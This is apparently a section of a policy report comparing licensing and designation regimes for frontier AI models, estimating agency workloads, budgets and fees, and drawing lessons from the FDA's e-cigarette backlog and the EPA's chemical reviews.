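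Time is the largest difference between these products and AI. Asbestos and ephedra injured people gradually, so each year of delay added roughly another year's harm and another year's evidence. The FDA spent ten years on ephedra, which would be far too long for AI, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with two newer versions between June and November 2026. Even the success with thalidomide depended on waiting, because the proof came from injured children in countries that had already allowed the drug. If a developer releases a model everywhere on the same day, regulators can't learn from earlier harm in another country. A staged release would restore some of that warning, but only for harms that appear quickly and stay small.

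The procedures used in these fields are a better guide for AI law than their track records. REACH shows that a legislature can make companies produce data on thousands of products while authorities keep the burden of justifying restrictions. Many registrations are of poor quality, which is a reason to pair such a duty with frequent checks. The asbestos case shows the risk of requiring an authority to prove too much besides danger. An AI law could require the regulator to provide evidence that a model is dangerous and that the chosen restriction is reasonable, without requiring proof that every milder measure would fail.

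A new AI law would also have to deal with models already in use. Exempting them would repeat the 1976 decision to leave 62,000 chemicals on the market, though the effects would usually fade sooner because developers replace their hosted models within a year or two. But an exemption for models with published weights could last as long as the one for asbestos did.

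## How much work each regime gives the agency

If the agency falls behind, licensing keeps safe models off the market while their applications wait to be read, whereas designation leaves dangerous models in use because nobody has had time to build a case against them. How soon an AI agency would fall behind depends on what the law counts as a new model, how many developers contest the agency's decisions, and how many experts the government can hire.

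### Reviewing every model or fighting over a few

Under licensing, the authority's yearly load is the number of applications, *N*, times the work that each review takes, *r*. Under designation, the authority spends a fixed amount, *M*, on watching all the developers, and a much larger amount per case, *c*, on each of the *k* cases that developers contest. The two regimes need the same staff when

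N × r = M + k × c, or k = (Nr − M) / c

A frontier law would cover few companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier labs. If each releases four new models a year, and six people need eight weeks to review one (about one staff-year), licensing takes 20 staff-years annually. Under designation, if two officials watch each company, monitoring takes 10 staff-years annually. If restricting one model for a year over its developer's objections takes another five staff-years, the two regimes require the same staff time at two contested cases a year.

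These inputs are guesses, because no authority has licensed a frontier model or defended a contested designation of one from start to finish. The review time may well be too low, because METR spent 11 weeks on one question about one company. If a review took four staff-years, licensing would need 80 staff-years, and the two regimes would require equal work at 14 cases.

The formula also leaves out some of the work of licensing. The authority must still look for developers that train or use models without a licence, and it may have to defend lawsuits from developers it refuses. If these tasks add 10 staff-years to the original 20, the two regimes require equal work at four cases.

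Licensing work grows with the total number of models, while designation work grows with the number that the authority considers dangerous and their developers want to keep. If one of the twenty models leads to a contested case, designation takes 15 staff-years and licensing takes 20. If capabilities advance until ten models do, designation takes 60, while licensing still takes about 20 plus the work of defending its refusals. A legislature that chooses designation because it needs fewer staff today could find the agency understaffed once many models are close to being considered dangerous.

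### Which changes need a new review

The figure of 20 assumes that only a new model needs an application, but developers also fine-tune their models, rewrite the standing instructions and connect new tools. Suppose each of the 20 models gets ten such updates a year, and a short review takes a tenth as long as a full one. The costs in the table are based on the think tank IFP's estimate that the full cost of a technical employee in government is about $350,000 a year.

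| What needs a review | Staff-years | Cost | Contested cases at which designation takes as much work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models only | 20 | $7 million | 2 |
| New models, plus a short review of each update | 40 | $14 million | 6 |
| New models, plus a full review of each update | 220 | $77 million | 42 |

The agency's workload therefore depends more on how a new system is defined than on the number of companies. Exempting every update would reduce the workload but would be risky, since better tools and prompts can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training computation. Variants made by customers could require far more work than any of these totals. If 1,000 businesses each adapted a licensed model and each variant needed only a short review, the agency would need another 100 staff-years.

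The FDA partly avoids repeat reviews of medical devices that contain AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its application. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An AI law could similarly let a developer file a simple notice for any update that raises the model's score on a standard set of research tasks by less than five percentage points. The limit would have to apply to the total rise since the last full review, or a developer could avoid review by splitting a large change into many small updates.

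Current American proposals mostly leave officials to decide which changes to a model trigger new obligations. OpenAI's June framework calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions but doesn't propose any. The FRONTIER Act would have an under secretary define "substantial modification", and a change that met the definition would trigger a new public report rather than a new approval.

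### How e-cigarette applications flooded the FDA

In 2016 the FDA extended its rules for new tobacco products to e-cigarettes. A company had to show that selling its product was appropriate for the protection of public health, and the law gave the agency 180 days to answer. Products already on sale that August could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. The FDA set a 2018 deadline for most of these applications, then postponed it to 2022. Pediatricians and health groups sued, and a federal judge brought the deadline forward to 2020. More than five million American school students reported using e-cigarettes in 2019, before the FDA had authorized any.

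By September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied to the FDA to sell over 6.5 million products, partly because each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size counted as a separate product. Spending one hour on each would have taken about 3,600 staff-years. One company accounted for about 4.5 million of the products, and the FDA turned those away because the applications lacked required material. The FDA charged no application fee. If it had charged the $37,000 per product that the EPA now charges most companies to review a new chemical, that one company would have owed about $167 billion.

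The FDA generally let makers that had applied on time keep selling for another year. By the end of that year, the agency had acted on about 93% of the applications but had authorized no e-cigarettes. The undecided applications included those for some of the best-selling brands. Juul, for example, applied in July 2020. The FDA refused its application in June 2022, suspended the refusal within two weeks and authorized the products in July 2025. Juul kept selling them for nearly all of those five years. By then the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, while thousands of others were on sale illegally.

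An agency that takes a shortcut to save a few months can face years of litigation. To get through the pile of applications for flavored products, the FDA looked for a trial or long-term study showing that the flavors helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did, and refused applications that had none. To save time, it didn't evaluate the companies' plans for keeping the products away from teenagers. Some applicants sued, arguing that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied, and an appeals court agreed. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside, but it sent the question of whether ignoring the marketing plans had been a harmless error back to the appeals court.

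The FDA's main problems were that companies could file cheaply for tiny product variations and that existing products stayed on sale during review. Lack of money mattered less, since the FDA's tobacco center collects about $712 million a year from the industry, although none of it comes from e-cigarette makers. An AI authority could not receive millions of applications for new frontier models, because each model costs too much to train. But a law that required a separate licence for every fine-tune, and let existing ones stay in use during review, would have the same two problems.

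### Keeping one model restricted for a year

Under designation, the authority opens its own cases, so developers can't flood it with applications. But it has to find those cases, which is hard without early access to models. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected users, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still didn't have access to it. The June order against Fable 5 began with a warning from another company. According to Sexton, that warning went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Tips take the authority little work to collect, but if it relies on them, it will mostly investigate the companies that rivals choose to report.

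After that, the authority has to build a record, defend it and keep it up to date. The table breaks down the five staff-years assumed for one case. The time limits come from the FRONTIER Act, but the amounts of work are again guesses.

| Day | Task | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Find the danger and confirm it with tests | 1 |
| 0 | Make the preliminary determination, then hold the hearing | 0.5 |
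| 45 | Make the finding for a final order | 0.5 |
| 135, 225 and 315 | Make a new finding for each renewal | 1.5 |
| From day 45 | Defend the order in court | 1.5 |

Keeping the model restricted for a year therefore takes one preliminary determination and four full findings, the last of which would run until day 405. The authority would probably have to repeat its tests with the latest tools for each renewal. If it restricted six models, it would have to make 30 determinations and findings a year, or one about every twelve days. If it missed a renewal date, that model would return to the market.

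Final orders that lasted 180 days would need one renewal in the first year rather than three, saving a staff-year per case. But a developer whose model was harmless might wait longer for the government to review the evidence again. Allowing 180 days only after a judge had upheld the order would save work in the cases where a mistake was least likely.

A developer can also replace a restricted model with a new one. The order would normally cover modified versions of the old model, but the agency would have to open a new case for an independently trained model. A licensing authority would also have to review the new model, but it could keep refusing the old one without further work.

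### What the US government can do now

CAISI would be the obvious agency for either job. According to IFP, its budget was about $15 million in the fiscal year that ended in September, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the budget at $10 million, presumably because the loan has run out. The $10 million is about an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI.

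The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring more funding, while critics fear political influence over test results.

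CAISI has continued to do technical work. NIST, its parent institute, lists 2026 evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai and a joint exercise with AISI. But the Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

Several groups have proposed much larger budgets. IFP estimates that $26 million a year would pay for a limited version of CAISI and $84 million for one that could carry out all the tasks the administration has given it. Sexton wants at least $100 million, the figure in an early draft of the FRONTIER Act. The bill as introduced authorizes no money for its new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write most of the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger range and adds $155–275 million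 in setup costs, partly for high-security computing.

| Agency or proposal | Budget per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, current appropriation | $10 million | Up to 28 |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Up to 77 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | Up to 191–442 |
| AISI in Britain | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million | Up to 240 |
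| Sexton | At least $100 million | Up to 285 or more |

The American staff numbers are each budget divided by $350,000. They are upper limits because this calculation leaves no money for computing or contractors. The British number is AISI's own, as reported by AI Directory.

On paper, CAISI's $10 million would cover the $7 million cost of reviewing 20 new models, but it would leave little for developing the tests. Test development accounts for $24.6 million of IFP's $84 million, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations. IFP expects many tests to last for years. This seems optimistic for the most capable models, since by February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of automated research.

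The time available for testing also affects how many people the authority needs. Under the June 2 executive order, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had suggested voluntary testing two or three weeks before general release. Fitting a staff-year of work into four weeks takes twelve people. A team of 28 could review two models at once, so if three companies were ready to release in the same month, one would have to wait.

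Congress had not settled the budget by mid-November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that senators had just published draft spending bills covering NIST, with a deadline of December 11. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to make CAISI permanent and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

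Even with enough funding, the government would struggle to hire experts. Most federal technical salaries can't exceed $195,200, though a few senior positions can pay up to $250,600. Mahmood (2026) compares these limits with the median software engineer's pay at leading AI companies, which is more than $500,000 (*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*). Experts who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Khan expects experts and classified computing facilities to be harder to get than ordinary computing power, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

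### Fees, auditors and AI reviewers

Fees are easier to collect under licensing, because the developer is asking for something valuable. The FDA charged about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 to review a new drug application with clinical data. The same fee on 20 frontier models would raise about $94 million, close to the amount Sexton wants. Each fee would be under 0.1% of revenue for a model that earned $5 billion. Fees also discourage mass filing like that which overwhelmed the FDA's tobacco center. However, a start-up might need a lower fee, and an agency that depends on fees has a reason to please its applicants.

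Designation involves no applications and therefore no application fees, so the authority would have to charge every covered developer a yearly levy. Charging only the developers it investigated would give it an incentive to open unnecessary cases. A levy of $20 million on each of five companies would raise $100 million. Because the companies would be funding investigations of themselves, they would probably lobby to keep the levy low. A legislature could protect the authority by setting the levy by formula rather than voting on it each year.

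Licensed private auditors can hire faster than a government agency because they can pay market salaries. Khan doubts that the US needs them for about five frontier labs. The federal government uses private assessors for cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to check, but with so few labs, government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent of the developers. By the estimates above, government testers would be enough if only new models need a review. If every update needs a full review, the authority would need 220 people and would probably have to use auditors.

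Because developers would pay these auditors, the authority should repeat a sample of their tests itself. Under licensing, this guards against a lenient report leading directly to a licence that should have been refused. The sample is even more useful under designation, because there is no application to prompt anyone to examine the system.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government's classified testing program could also draw experts from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities. Using these centers would add a step to each assessment, and they have other government work, but it would avoid a conflict of interest because they don't depend on AI developers for money.

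AI could reduce the work in both regimes, particularly the reading of hundreds of pages of model output that evaluators now check by hand. It would probably help more with testing than with hearings and lawsuits. If AI halved the work of reviewing and watching but cut the work on a contested case only from five staff-years to four, licensing would need 10 staff-years and designation would need 5 plus 4 per case. The two regimes would then need equal staff time at 1.25 contested cases rather than two, which favors licensing.

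But developers can use AI too. A company that can generate a thousand-page safety case overnight may submit more and longer applications, which would cancel part of the saving. It could also use AI to draft repeated requests to lift an order. In either regime, the authority would need a reviewing model that no developer had tuned to approve its own products, and people to check a random sample of the model's conclusions.

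### Why overload causes opposite mistakes

Suppose 40 models a year need a full review, 10% of them are dangerous, and the authority has 28 people. Under licensing, it can review 28 models, and the other 12 must wait. On average, about 11 of those 12 are safe, so the staff shortage mostly causes false stops. If this happens every year and no developer withdraws, 36 models will be waiting after three years, which is more than a year's work.

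Under designation, watching the companies takes 10 of the authority's 28 staff, and the other 18 can handle three contested cases. There are four dangerous models, so even if the authority always picks the right targets and wins every case, the staff shortage leaves at least one in use, which is a false clearance. The shortage also encourages developers to contest every order, because each contested case leaves fewer staff for the next.

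The shortage causes eleven false stops under licensing and one false clearance under designation. Which is worse depends on how much each error costs. If a false stop costs $20 billion and a false clearance $80 billion, the shortage costs about $220 billion under licensing and $80 billion under designation. If they cost $1 billion and $99 billion, it costs $11 billion under licensing and $99 billion under designation. The licensing totals overstate the harm when the queue is short, because a model that waits three months loses only part of its value.

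The EPA's reviews of new chemicals show how the default determines whether a backlog lets unsafe products through or holds safe ones back. Until 2016, a company could go ahead with a new chemical after 90 days even if the EPA hadn't finished its review, but now it has to wait. According to GAO, the agency typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days in the years after the change. If the EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, which compensates the company a little but takes money from an agency that is already behind. The 2016 law also required more analysis of each chemical, so the change of default doesn't explain the delays by itself, but it does explain why companies now have to wait through them.

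A licensing law's deadline can undo this protection. Under OpenAI's June framework, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish the evaluation in time, even if a staff shortage caused the delay. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. A company might time its release for a month when rivals were submitting models. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

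The length of the extension should depend on how the developer plans to release the model. If the developer will offer it through its own servers, the law could allow one 30-day extension and then permit the release, because the authority could still stop the model later. If the developer wants to publish the weights of a model near the danger threshold, it should have to wait for a decision, however long the queue. The authority should review those applications first, since a delay harms a developer more when it has no date after which it may proceed.
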